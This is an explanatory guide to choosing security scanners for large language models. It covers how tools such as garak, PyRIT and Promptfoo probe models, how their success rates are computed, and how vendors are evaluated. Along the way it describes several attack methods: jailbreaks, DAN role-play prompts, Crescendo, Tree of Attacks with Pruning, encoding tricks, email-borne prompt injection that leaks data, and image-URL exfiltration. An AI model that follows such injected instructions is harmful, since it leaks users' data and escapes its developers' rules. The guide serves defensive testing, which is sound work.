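# How to choose a security scanner for a large language model

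## What does an LLM security scanner do?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An LLM security scanner tests a model, its files, or an application built on it for security weaknesses and reports the results. Most scanners send adversarial inputs to the model or application under test (the target) and check the answers. Many of these inputs are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an input that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output.

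LLM security scanning grew out of red teaming, a term computer security borrowed from the military for attacking a system to find its weak points. At first, people red-teamed LLMs by hand. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the scanner of that name, described red teams that relied on code from academic papers and tips from Twitter and Discord, which made tests hard to repeat. Microsoft (2024) released its own framework, PyRIT, in February of the same year. By November 2026, *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) compared 16 tools, ten open source and six commercial.

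### One test, from prompt to report

Garak, a scanner maintained by NVIDIA, is a convenient example because its documentation names every part. Derczynski and colleagues modelled it on Nmap, a network scanner that sends packets to machines and analyses the responses. Garak sends prompts to a language model and analyses the responses.

One of garak's tamer tests checks whether the code a chatbot writes imports software packages that do not exist. Garak's documentation explains that an attacker who finds such an invented name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for the model to recommend it again.

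The test starts with a probe, which is one packaged test: a set of adversarial inputs aimed at one weakness. Here the inputs are requests for code. A component called the harness passes them to a generator. That is an odd name for what is really a connector, the piece that carries a prompt to the target and brings the answer back. It can wrap a model on the tester's own machine, a commercial service, a Python function or a web address that returns text. LLM answers vary from one run to the next, so garak sends each prompt several times. (garak's configuration reference gives five as the default and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the package page, gives ten, so it is worth reading the number off the settings of the actual run.)

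Next, a detector examines each answer. To find invented packages, it compares the imports in the code with a list of packages that exist. garak's default list dates from 9 December 2021, so a model can trigger a false alarm by naming a real package released after that date. The detector gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. A component that garak calls the evaluator then compares the score with a threshold, 0.5 by default, and logs the hits.

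Outside garak, "evaluator" usually means the whole component that decides whether an attack succeeded, including both the score and the threshold. Other tools call this component a detector, judge or scorer. *When Scanners Lie* (2026), a study of how unstable these verdicts can be, describes the same sequence for scanners in general: the tool runs many attacks, an automated component gives each response a binary label, and the labels are combined into a summary figure.

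garak ends a run with a full record of prompts, answers and scores, the log of hits, and a summary for human readers. garak's *Reporting* page explains that the summary grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), both in absolute terms and against a set of other recently tested models. When it combines grades it takes the lowest, so that one bad failure does not disappear into an average.

PyRIT and Promptfoo, a scanner for LLM applications, have the same parts under different names. The PyRIT names below are those of version 0.11.0, as described in AppSec Santa, a guide to security tools. Newer PyRIT code uses "attack" instead of "orchestrator".

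| Job | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the adversarial input | probe | dataset, orchestrator | plugin |
| Disguise or vary the input | buff | converter | strategy |
| Connect to the target | generator | target | provider |
| Decide whether the attack worked | detector, evaluator | scorer | grader |
| Keep the results | report, hit log | memory | report |

The match is only rough. For example, a Promptfoo strategy can conduct a whole conversation, while a garak buff only changes the model's settings or alters the prompt by paraphrasing or encoding it.

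### What the success rate counts

The main result is usually the attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of attempts the evaluator labels successful divided by the total number of attempts. If a tester sends five prompts twice each and the evaluator labels three of the ten answers as successes, the ASR is 30%. The pass rate, which garak also uses, is the remaining 70%.

The ASR also depends on which attempts are counted. If one of the other seven attempts ended in a timeout, a scanner could count it as a successful defence or leave it out of the total. Leaving it out raises the ASR from 30% to 33% (three of nine), though the target has behaved no differently. garak leaves out answers it cannot score. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents (LLM applications that can call tools and act over several steps), leaves out attacks that end in an error, according to the *Scoring attacks*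 page of its documentation.

The word "attempt" can also mislead. In garak's *attempt* documentation, it means one prompt together with all the answers to it, but garak's ASR counts each answer separately. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show how the successes are distributed across prompts. In the example, the 30% ASR could come from three successes on three different prompts, in which case 60% of the prompts got through at least once, or from three successes on only two prompts, in which case 40% did.

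An attacker can retry, so the share of prompts that ever get through is often the more worrying number. garak reports it as hit@k, the chance that at least one of k tries at a prompt succeeds, averaged over all prompts. The formula comes from work by Chen and colleagues (2021) on models that write code. For a prompt with n answers, c of them hits:

$$\text{hit@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

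The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn at random from the n are all failures. A prompt that succeeds once in five tries scores 20% for k = 1, 60% for k = 3 and 100% for k = 5. A scan with more repeats tends to look worse at its highest k, so two scans can be compared fairly only at the same k.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval around 3 successes in 10 would run from about 7% to 65%. By default, garak prints no interval for fewer than 30 evaluated answers.

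Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* reports that choices about what counts as an attempt, what counts as a success, and which prompts to use can together change ASR by 50 percentage points or more. Readers can learn little about the target from an ASR reported without those details.

### Static, adaptive and multi-turn attacks

A static attack uses inputs written before the scan. The tester can send the same prompts to two models, or to one model before and after a change, and knows roughly what the run will cost. Many of garak's probes work this way, but Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan makes the audit brittle and covers only a small part of what a user could type. Developers can also harden a model against well-known prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

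An adaptive attack chooses its next input based on the target's answers, usually with a second LLM. For garak's version, Derczynski and colleagues further trained a model on conversations in which earlier models had failed, and garak has this model converse with the target. According to a June 2026 copy of NVIDIA's package page, the module is still a prototype, uses GPT-2, a model from 2019, and tries to elicit only toxic output. So "adaptive" on a feature list means little unless the reader also knows which model runs the attack and what output it tries to elicit.

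A multi-turn attack takes place over several exchanges in one conversation. It is not necessarily adaptive, though product pages tend to treat the two properties as the same. A fixed script of five messages, for example, is multi-turn but static. Two of the methods that AppSec Santa lists for PyRIT also show the difference. Crescendo opens with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden subject in small steps, each building on the target's last reply, so it is both multi-turn and adaptive. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, discards the weak ones and refines the rest. This is adaptive but need not be multi-turn, because every prompt can go to the target in a fresh conversation.

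Scanners have been adding attacks that run over several turns of conversation. Cankurt (2026), in *Garak*, reports that version 0.15.0 of the tool added a multi-turn probe and another that tests the tools available to an agent. Rivera Campos (2025), of the French testing company Giskard, announced in *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* that the company's platform, Giskard Hub, now had more than 40 probes and attacks that adapt during the conversation. The same announcement, a vendor's account of its own product, describes Giskard's open-source scanner of the time as basic heuristic testing. A tester who reads about "Giskard" therefore has to find out which scanner the writer means.

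### Rules and models as evaluators

A rule-based evaluator checks the answer against a fixed rule, such as a phrase, a pattern or a list of packages. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same answer. Anyone can read the rule to see why an answer failed. garak has such detectors for a family of well-known jailbreaks. They look for the stock phrases that a jailbroken model tends to print, so they miss cases where the model complies without using those phrases, and they wrongly count a refusal that repeats one as a successful jailbreak.

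An LLM-based evaluator sends the target's answer to another model, along with a description of what would count as success, and uses that model's verdict. Unlike a list of phrases, it can judge meaning, and it may be the only automatic way to answer an open question like "did the target give useful help with this?" However, it requires an extra model call per answer, and the verdict depends on the judging model and its instructions.

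The reported success rate also depends on the threshold. In Strands Agents, the evaluator's score allows for partial success, and the default cut-off of 0.3 counts an attack as a breach if it got the target to engage with the request, even without a full violation. At 0.7, only substantial compromise counts. A tester could report two quite different success rates from the same transcripts by changing this setting. The low default is defensible for finding near-misses, but it is a poor basis for announcing how often a product breaks.

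garak also uses something in between, machine-learning classifiers that their developers trained to spot one type of output, for instance toxic language. A classifier generalises better than a list of words but offers no rule to read. Evaluators of every kind make mistakes, which is why garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* measures detectors against answers with known labels.

### Tools that resemble scanners

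A guardrail is a filter around a model that blocks or alters inputs or outputs while people use the application. A scanner attacks the application to see what gets through, and doesn't protect anyone by itself. Testers often scan an application with its guardrail switched on, and the result then describes the application and guardrail together. Some companies sell both kinds of tool. Agent Security Index, for example, lists Gray Swan as selling one product for continuous testing and another for protection at run time.

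Research benchmarks are harder to separate from scanners. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models or defences. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, measures prompt-injection attacks on agents and the defences against them. CyberSecEval, from Meta, measures security risks such as insecure generated code. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for running many kinds of evaluation. Derczynski and colleagues argue that security testing should aim at exploration and discovery, because a benchmark loses value as attackers look for new routes and defenders tune their models to the known ones. This describes the purpose of scanners fairly, but it distinguishes them from benchmarks less well, because garak's own static probes are a fixed set of tests and its report ranks the target against other models.

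The phrase "LLM scanner" also covers tools that use an LLM to find flaws in ordinary source code rather than in an LLM. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested 15 code scanners, ten of them general-purpose LLM configurations, on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects. Pellew and Raza disclose that the product in first place in their main ranking is their own company's. Even a flawless ranking of this type would measure how well a model reads code, not whether anyone can jailbreak it.

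Some products, such as Promptfoo, both attack applications and review proposed code changes for LLM-related security problems. Other tools inspect model files or configurations without sending any prompts. NVIDIA's *Is it possible to audit a model for vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these jobs as complementary, with an audit that includes the usual software checks as well as tests of how the model behaves under attack.

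### The main tools

Except for CyberSecEval's, the licences and versions below come from Agent Security Index, which took them from GitHub on 9 November 2026. The package page for Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* shows the same version as the index.

| Tool | Maker | Licence | Method | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Ready-made probes, mostly static, some adaptive | 0.17.1 (October 2026) |
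| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Python framework for scripted single-turn and multi-turn attacks | 1.1.0 (September 2026) |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | Quality tests and attacks on applications, repeatable at each code change | 0.125.1 (October 2026) |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | Open-source testing library; commercial platform for adaptive attacks | giskard-agents 1.0.6 (October 2026) |
| DeepTeam | Confident AI | Apache 2.0 | Attacks on LLMs and agents, run from Python | 1.0.9 (November 2025) |
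| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | Attacks on agents, plus scans of their add-ons and infrastructure | 4.6.9 (November 2026) |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | MIT | Benchmark suite for security risks | CyberSecEval 4 (2025) |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | Framework for running evaluations | 0.3.288 (November 2026) |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | MIT | Benchmark for prompt injection against agents | 0.1.35 (October 2025) |

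The version column will soon be out of date. Rubinlake's *Garak* lists releases of garak in May, August and September 2026, and 0.17.1 followed in October. New releases can add probes and detectors, so two garak scans from the same year may not run the same tests, and a scan report should state the version used. Scanners can also change owners. OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, and the project's page now describes it as part of OpenAI, still open source under the MIT licence. That need not affect the results, but a buyer who uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's should know about the connection.

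Which of these tools to choose depends on the purpose of the test, the type of vulnerability, the target's architecture, the tester's access and environment, the accuracy of the verdicts, and the time, money and compute available.

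## How does the purpose of the test affect the choice?

A scan result that serves one purpose can be useless for another. A developer checking whether a recent change broke something needs to run the same test as last time. A company worried about one particular leak may need a new test, because existing ones may not cover it.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that choosing a tool makes some tests possible and rules others out. Its example is a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. With lockpicks and rope, the team can test the building's physical defences. It can't easily test whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the vault, and the lockpicks might even give the team away. If persuasion is the real danger, the team's failure to break in would give the bank false confidence.

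CSET therefore recommends defining the threat model before choosing a tool. A threat model describes the system, the people involved, what could go wrong and what harm would follow. Every tool also has a built-in threat model, because its developers had to decide what kinds of attacker and target it would support. In one of CSET's cases, a tool uses prompt injection to trick a company's assistant into emailing out confidential data. That tool is little help in testing whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own while a well-meaning employee is using it, because the tool simulates an attacker and this second case has none.

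### Ready-made suites and programmable toolkits

CSET surveyed 23 tools, 18 of which could run tests against a target. The other five helped in different ways, such as generating prompts. CSET's range runs from benchmark-style tools such as garak, which come with their own prompts and procedure, to evaluation harnesses such as Inspect, which provide a framework for running tests but leave testers to supply the data and write the code. Researchers at Fujitsu, who compared four scanners, proposed a similar range from ready-made to do-it-yourself.

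Garak, Inspect and PyRIT differ in how much of the test the user has to design. A garak user can pick a target and a list of probes and leave the rest to NVIDIA, while an Inspect user has to decide what to ask and what counts as a failure. PyRIT is closer to Inspect, because it supplies attack methods but the tester has to combine them in a script. This distinction is more useful than CSET's description of garak as a static dataset, which is slightly oversimplified because garak also has a few adaptive probes.

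Promptfoo is somewhere in the middle. The tester describes the prompts, the target and the pass conditions in a configuration file and starts the run from the command line. The developer Tim Deschryver notes in *Testing AI prompts and comparing models with promptfoo* that testers can also write their own pass conditions in JavaScript, Python or Ruby.

Tools further along this range require more skill. CSET finds graphical interfaces useful for non-technical testers with small jobs, but rigid and awkward for large amounts of data. Command-line tools require slightly more technical knowledge, and their text output gets hard to read after a few dozen queries. A Python library requires programming skills, but lets users build almost any test, as well as a simpler interface for their colleagues. A team without programmers may have to accept the threat models built in by the tool's developers,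 even if it chooses a harness.

A test may require skills other than programming. In a test of legal advice, for example, a lawyer may be better than a programmer at spotting harmful answers. If only the programmer can operate the tool, the lawyer will need some other way to get the transcripts.

### A first broad survey

A first survey should show the tester where to look for weaknesses in the target. Breadth matters most, so a ready-made suite is the natural choice. False alarms are tolerable at this stage because someone will read the flagged answers before acting on them. Missed attacks are worse because nobody is likely to read the answers the evaluator marked as safe.

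A tester with a large suite has to decide which probes to run and which failures to worry about. garak helps with both decisions by sorting its probes into tiers. A probe ranks higher if it points to a security risk, if the other conditions an attacker would need are common, or if it tests how well the target resists adversarial prompts. For example, a probe for attacks on Jinja, a popular templating language, is more useful than one for a language that ran only on the VAX, a computer line from the 1970s.

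| Tier | Typical probes | Response to a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: of concern | Code exploits, terminal control codes, well-known jailbreaks | Examine it, alert the security or alignment team, consider adding it to the model card |
| 2: compete with the state of the art | Malware generation, repeating copyrighted text | Examine it, consider adding it to the model card |
| 3: informational | Encoded text, model file formats | Treat as tier 2 if it matters for the intended use |
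| 9: unlisted | Duplicated, deprecated, unstable or non-adversarial probes | Usually ignore it |

(A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits.)

garak calls a result low if its pass rate is below 40% or its z-score is below −0.125. The z-score is how many standard deviations the target's score is above or below the average of a reference group of models. If those models' scores followed a bell curve, about 45% of them would fall below −0.125, so a z-score below the threshold is weak evidence of a problem on its own. The 40% threshold can miss problems, because a target that fails half of its tests still clears it.

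garak's documentation also offers a second reading of the tiers, meant for deployed systems rather than bare models. On that reading, any tier 1 pass rate below 100% suggests a possible vulnerability. This is the better rule for a company surveying its own application, since one working exploit may be all an attacker needs. The 40% line and the z-score make more sense for someone judging a model that isn't yet part of any product.

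The tiers are also based on a definition of security as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data. Under that definition, getting a model to say rude things is a financial or reputational risk, not a security failure. A homework tutor for children would probably need the probes ranked differently. garak allows for this in tier 3, whose probes become important when they match the tester's use case.

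### A regression check on each release

A regression occurs when a change breaks something that used to work. A regression test has to show whether the new version of the target is worse than the last, so everything else should stay the same, including the prompts, the evaluator and the scanner version. Static attacks suit this job well because their prompts are fixed. Many teams run these tests in a CI/CD pipeline, the automated process that builds and tests each new version of their software.

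Promptfoo fits this routine because its configuration can be stored with the application's code. OpenAI (2026) is winding down its evaluation product, Evals, and recommends Promptfoo as the replacement. In its migration guide, OpenAI warns users to validate any grader they recreate, especially one that relies on an LLM, before using it to make decisions about regressions. If the judging model changes, the success rate can change even when the target hasn't. Deschryver recommends starting with fixed rules where a requirement is precise enough.

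Promptfoo can save time by reusing cached answers, but these can't reveal faults that appeared after they were stored. The example run in OpenAI's guide turns the cache off.

Even when the prompts are fixed, the target's answers vary randomly. Suppose a team fixes a weakness, but a later release reintroduces it and the attack works on 10% of tries. If the tries are independent, a check that sends the attack five times has only a 41% chance of catching the problem. Twenty tries raise that to 88%. A short check on every release is still useful, but the most serious known attacks are worth repeating more times.

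A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. CSET points out that a static tool can't cover new attack methods unless a developer updates it, and that many existing tools have no active developer. But if new attacks are added to the old set, its results can no longer be compared with those from earlier releases. One solution is to keep the old set unchanged and report new attacks separately until they also have results from earlier releases to compare against.

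### A comparison of candidate models

Someone choosing between models needs to know that a difference in scores comes from the models and not from the tests. Each model should therefore get the same prompts, the same number of times, with the same evaluator. Promptfoo can send one set of test cases to models from several companies and show the answers side by side, along with their cost and speed.

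However, using the same prompts for every model isn't always fair. Deschryver warns that different models may need different prompts to achieve comparable results. Instructions that a team has polished for its current model could put the others at a disadvantage. A team choosing which model to build on should adapt the instructions for each candidate but use the same attacks on all of them. It should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look like the safest one.

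A small difference between two models' test results may be due to chance. Suppose an attack suite succeeds on 10 of 100 attempts against one model and 16 of 100 against another. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −3 to +15 percentage points, so the model that looks worse might be slightly better. With 1,000 attempts each and the same rates, the interval narrows to roughly 3 to 9 points, which is enough to favour the first model on this suite.

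Adaptive attacks make models harder to compare because the attacking model writes different prompts for each target. A low score could mean that the target is robust or that the attacker happened to write weak prompts. But static prompts alone favour models whose developers have trained them against published attacks. A reasonable compromise is to rank all the candidates with a fixed set of prompts, then run repeated adaptive attacks against the top two or three, with the same attacker and budget for each.

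### A deep test of one feared outcome

In one of CSET's example threat models, a company's AI assistant can read and send emails and has access to private data. An attacker who knows something about the system hides instructions in an email, and the assistant follows them and sends the data out. A company worried about this attack learns little from an average result across fifty types of attack. It needs a test that either finds a working way to leak the data or records serious attempts that failed.

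This purpose calls for a programmable tool. The testers may have to build a copy of the mailbox, plant fake secrets in it and change the hidden instructions after each failure. They also need an evaluator for this specific outcome, which could be a simple rule that checks whether a planted secret appears in outgoing mail. Such a rule is more reliable than asking another LLM whether the assistant's reply looks dangerous.

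People disagree about how much of the work to automate. Tools such as PyRIT can save a great deal of human effort by using one AI system to attack another. CSET objects that generative AI struggles with the creativity that red teaming needs, and that an AI tester's competence is harder to judge than a person's, because people have education, careers and reputations to go by. The first objection depends on the attacking model and may weaken as models improve. The second is harder to dismiss, because a test with no successful attacks could mean either that the attacker was weak or that the target was strong.

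For that reason, testers who report that their attacks failed should also state how hard they tried. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attempts of the same kind, and a different method could work the first time.

When a deep test does find a route, the team can add it to the regression set and check every later release for it.

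### Evidence for an auditor or a customer

An auditor didn't watch the test and has no reason to take the tester's word for it, so the report has to let them trace each claim back to the prompts, answers and settings, and to the rule behind each verdict. CSET's survey distinguishes tools that output full query logs from those that output summary statistics such as the attack success rate (ASR). Summaries are easier to compare, but readers can't verify them without the logs, and a log of thousands of exchanges is too long for most people to use. An auditor needs both, with a way to get from a number in the summary to the exchanges behind it.

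Companies often buy this evidence from a testing firm or the maker of a commercial scanner. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, wrote *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) to help these buyers tell meaningful adversarial testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) describes the criteria in detail.

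OWASP divides targets into simple and advanced systems. Simple systems include chatbots, internal assistants and applications that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model. For these, OWASP expects vendors to offer multi-turn attacks, manipulation through assumed personas and attacks on the retrieval step. Advanced systems include agents that call tools, groups of agents that work together, and systems built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Many carry information from one session to the next, so testing across sessions is a minimum requirement. Vendors should also check whether a user-level agent gives access to tools meant only for administrators.

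Help Net Security also describes the signs that OWASP tells buyers to look for:

| Good signs | Poor signs |
|---|---|
| Multi-turn tests that others can reproduce | Stock jailbreak collections presented as original work |
| Custom tests that find something new | Promises of one-click testing or complete coverage |
| Human checks of the most serious findings | Scores with no explanation of how the vendor calculated them |
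| Tests of systems that keep memory or state | Tests of the model's text that ignore tool calls and actions |
| Reports that connect technical failures to business impact | |

These signs suit a deep test or an audit better than a regression check. A stock collection of jailbreaks can be a good regression set, though a vendor shouldn't sell it as original research. The expectation of human checks is also hard to meet. In CSET's survey, more than half of the tools that could run tests used AI models as scorers, and CSET found none with explicit support for human scoring. A buyer may therefore need to ask who reads the transcripts and with what tool.

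OWASP also wants vendors to keep logs that allow an exact replay of multi-step attacks. An LLM may answer the same messages differently on replay, so the log should also include the original answers. Without them, an attack that worked once and then failed on replay would look like a mistake by the tester.

usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), a review by a German security-testing firm, calls the guide's split between simple and advanced systems too broad, because even a supposedly simple chatbot can handle sensitive data, connect to internal systems or trigger actions. usd also thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and pays too little attention to the websites, apps and servers around the model. The firm sells tests by human experts, so its view of automated tools deserves somewhat less weight. Its objection to the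 split is sound, though, and a buyer should list what the application can read and do before deciding which of OWASP's two sets of criteria applies.

### Does it matter who owns the scanner?

Who owns the scanner matters most when a test compares different companies' models or has to convince an outsider. For example, OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a scanner that can test both OpenAI's models and its competitors'.

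OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, subject to customary closing conditions. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were not public. Promptfoo confirmed in a notice dated 16 March that it had joined OpenAI.

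According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, developers had adopted Promptfoo believing it belonged to their community, not to any one vendor. Ashley (2026), in *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*, advised companies that use it across several AI providers to assess the risk of lock-in immediately. Ashley, an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that works for many technology companies, expected Frontier's commercial plans to test OpenAI's commitment to other providers. Both pieces were published within days of the acquisition announcement, so they are arguments about incentives, not evidence that OpenAI had changed the tool.

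Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source, continue serving existing customers and support a diverse range of providers and models. OpenAI also promised to keep building the open-source project. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* noted that neither company had published a timetable for moving Promptfoo's features into Frontier.

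So far the public project is consistent with those promises. Promptfoo still offers side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and AppSec Santa lists a release that added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The MIT licence lets anyone keep, inspect and modify the code they already have, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to write new attacks for the free version or to give rivals' models the same attention as its own.

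Like Promptfoo's owner, NVIDIA (the maker of garak) and Microsoft (the maker of PyRIT) release AI models and so have an interest in the results. This hardly matters when a company is checking its own chatbot for regressions. For a purchase decision or an audit, the tester can save the transcripts, have people grade a sample without knowing which model wrote which answer, and repeat the most important tests with a scanner from a different owner.

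## Which scanners test for which vulnerabilities?

Two scanners that both list "data leakage" as a feature may test for different weaknesses. One might check whether the model recites newspaper articles from its training data, and the other whether it reveals the developer's private instructions. It helps to look beyond the feature list and check what each tool counts as a successful attack and how its evaluator recognises one.

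### The OWASP Top 10

Giskard and garak both label their tests with entries from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. A scanner can at least partly test for six of the ten risks just by sending prompts.

| Class | What counts as a success | Evaluator that can recognise it | OWASP 2026 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
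| Jailbreak | Output the model's developer trained it to refuse | LLM judge or trained classifier | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Direct prompt injection | The application follows the attacker's instruction | Search for a set phrase | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| System-prompt leakage | The answer reveals hidden instructions | Exact marker, text overlap, LLM judge for paraphrases | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
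| Replay of training data | The answer reproduces training text | Comparison with the original | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Malicious code | The model writes malware or part of it | LLM judge or classifier | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Insecure code | An ordinary request produces vulnerable code | Static analysis | LLM07 Misinformation |
| Invented packages | The code imports a package that doesn't exist | List of real packages | LLM07 Misinformation |
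| Unsafe output | The answer contains something another program would run or load | Pattern rule, then a test in that program | LLM10 Improper Output Handling |
| Runaway resource use | A cheap request causes a disproportionate cost | Meter for tokens, time or money | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |

Some of the matches in the last column are loose. OWASP has no separate entry for jailbreaks or malware written on request, and prompt injection is the closest. Insecure code and invented packages fit under misinformation because, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains, OWASP is now concerned about wrong answers that end up in production code or trigger actions.

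Testing for the other four entries requires more than prompts. Excessive agency and weaknesses in document retrieval depend on what the application can do and read, as does indirect prompt injection. Finding supply-chain flaws requires a file scanner. Poisoned training data is hard to find by prompting because a poisoned model may behave normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger.

OWASP's top-ten ranking is a poor guide to which probes to run. Invicti, a security vendor, reports that a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents for the rest, though only 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten and misinformation would have been near the top. OWASP says this is because security teams already work hard to defend against prompt injection, so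 fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the incidents come from vulnerability databases, which may never record a case where someone got a chatbot to ignore its instructions.

The entry numbers also change between editions. Giskard's *Internal Information Exposure* includes the year when it cites an entry, as in LLM07:2025, but garak leaves it out. Garak's training-data probes carry the tags llm06 and llm10, which in the 2026 list mean unbounded consumption and improper output handling. The llm06 tag fits the 2023–24 edition, where sensitive information disclosure was sixth, according to SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions*. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* includes a setting for probe tags. A tester who used it to select llm06 for unbounded consumption would instead get tests of whether the model recites newspaper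 articles.

### Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection

A jailbreak gets a model to break the rules of the company that trained it, while a direct prompt injection gets it to break the rules of the application's developer. If a user tells a bank's chatbot to forget its instructions and write a pirate poem, and it does, that is a direct prompt injection. It isn't a jailbreak, because nobody trained the model to refuse pirate poems.

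Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks. The tester can have the attack demand a particular phrase, and the evaluator then only has to look for that phrase. Jailbreaks usually need a judge that can assess meaning, because a model may agree to a request but offer nothing useful, or refuse at first and then give the forbidden answer.

Scanners don't always separate jailbreaks from prompt injection. garak has a family of probes, or tests, based on DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which ask the model to play a character without rules. People generally call these prompts jailbreaks, but NVIDIA's *Probe Reference* gives the goal of most DAN probes as making the model disregard its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. That goal is closer to prompt injection, so a tester should check each probe's goal and detector.

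Some hits also reflect a model's competence. garak's encoding probes try to make the target output a message given to it in Base64, Morse code or another encoding. If it does, an attacker might get the same message past a filter that reads only plain text. NVIDIA found ChatGPT much more susceptible to these probes than text-babbage-001, an older model that was vulnerable to only two of the encodings. The older model probably couldn't decode the rest, so ranking the two on these probes alone would make the weaker model look safer.

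### Replay of training data

Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text. This is a legal problem if the text is copyrighted and a privacy problem if it contains personal data.

garak tests for it in two ways. A completion probe gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it continues with the original words. A cloze probe removes a name from a passage and asks the model to fill it in. The passages come from the Guardian, the New York Times, the Harry Potter books and other literature. garak's detector compares the answer with a list of expected strings. A correct completion is stronger evidence of memorisation than a correct name, since a model could work out a missing name in a Harry Potter passage from general knowledge of the plot.

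These probes can be small. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a garak test of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 on completions of New York Times passages. All 30 of the model's answers passed. If the answers were independent, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. They probably weren't, because garak sends each prompt several times. With five answers per prompt, 30 answers would cover only six passages.

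A perfect score also doesn't show whether a model reproduces a company's own data. For example, a hospital that has trained a model further on patient letters needs completion tests built from those letters. It can use the same method, and it already has the originals to compare with the model's answers.

Another approach is to get the model to repeat itself, which may lead it to output training text. garak has probes for this, and *Fuzz AI Files* describes ready-made inputs for it in ZAP, an open-source web application scanner. Such a leak is harder to score because the tester doesn't know in advance which text the model will output.

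### Generated code and invented packages

"Code security" on a feature list can refer to two unrelated tests. One checks whether the model will write malware for an attacker. The four malwaregen probes in garak do this, with requests that range from a complete program to a single component. The other checks whether the model makes security mistakes when it helps an honest programmer.

The insecure-code tests in Meta's CyberSecEval check whether a model writes vulnerable code by mistake. They give the model an ordinary programming task or the start of a program to continue. A static analyser, which reads code without running it, then checks the result for patterns that match known types of vulnerability. It misses flaws that none of its rules describe and can flag code that is safe in context. A model that refuses every request for malware could still do badly on these tests, so a company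 choosing a coding assistant needs them more than it needs malwaregen.

Among the families in NVIDIA's list of garak probes, only the tests for invented packages request ordinary code and check it for mistakes. In one example from *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a developer asks for Python code to make a password safe to store, and the model imports securehashlib, a plausibly named package that didn't exist. According to an article published by USENIX, a computing association, retrieval and agentic models have greatly reduced hallucinations of all kinds but haven't eliminated them.

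garak's package probes now cover seven programming languages. The evaluator needs a list of real packages for each one. garak's general notes still say that the Python list dates from December 2021, but the detector's own default setting names a list from 31 October 2024. The Dart, Perl and Raku lists date from August 2025.

An old package list causes false alarms about new packages, but a newer one can cause the detector to miss malware. If the model invents a package name and an attacker later publishes malware under it, a list made after that date will contain the name, and the detector will pass the answer even though it is now dangerous. A tester worried about this can look up when each suggested package first appeared and who published it.

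### Unsafe output and runaway resource use

A model's answer often goes to another program, such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. Text that is harmless to a human reader can trigger an action in that program. For example, some chat windows automatically load any image whose web address appears in an answer. If an attacker gets the model to put private text into the address of an image on the attacker's server, that server receives the text when the window tries to load the image. Invicti reports that OWASP's entry on output handling now explicitly covers this attack, along with control codes that move the cursor or change settings in a terminal.

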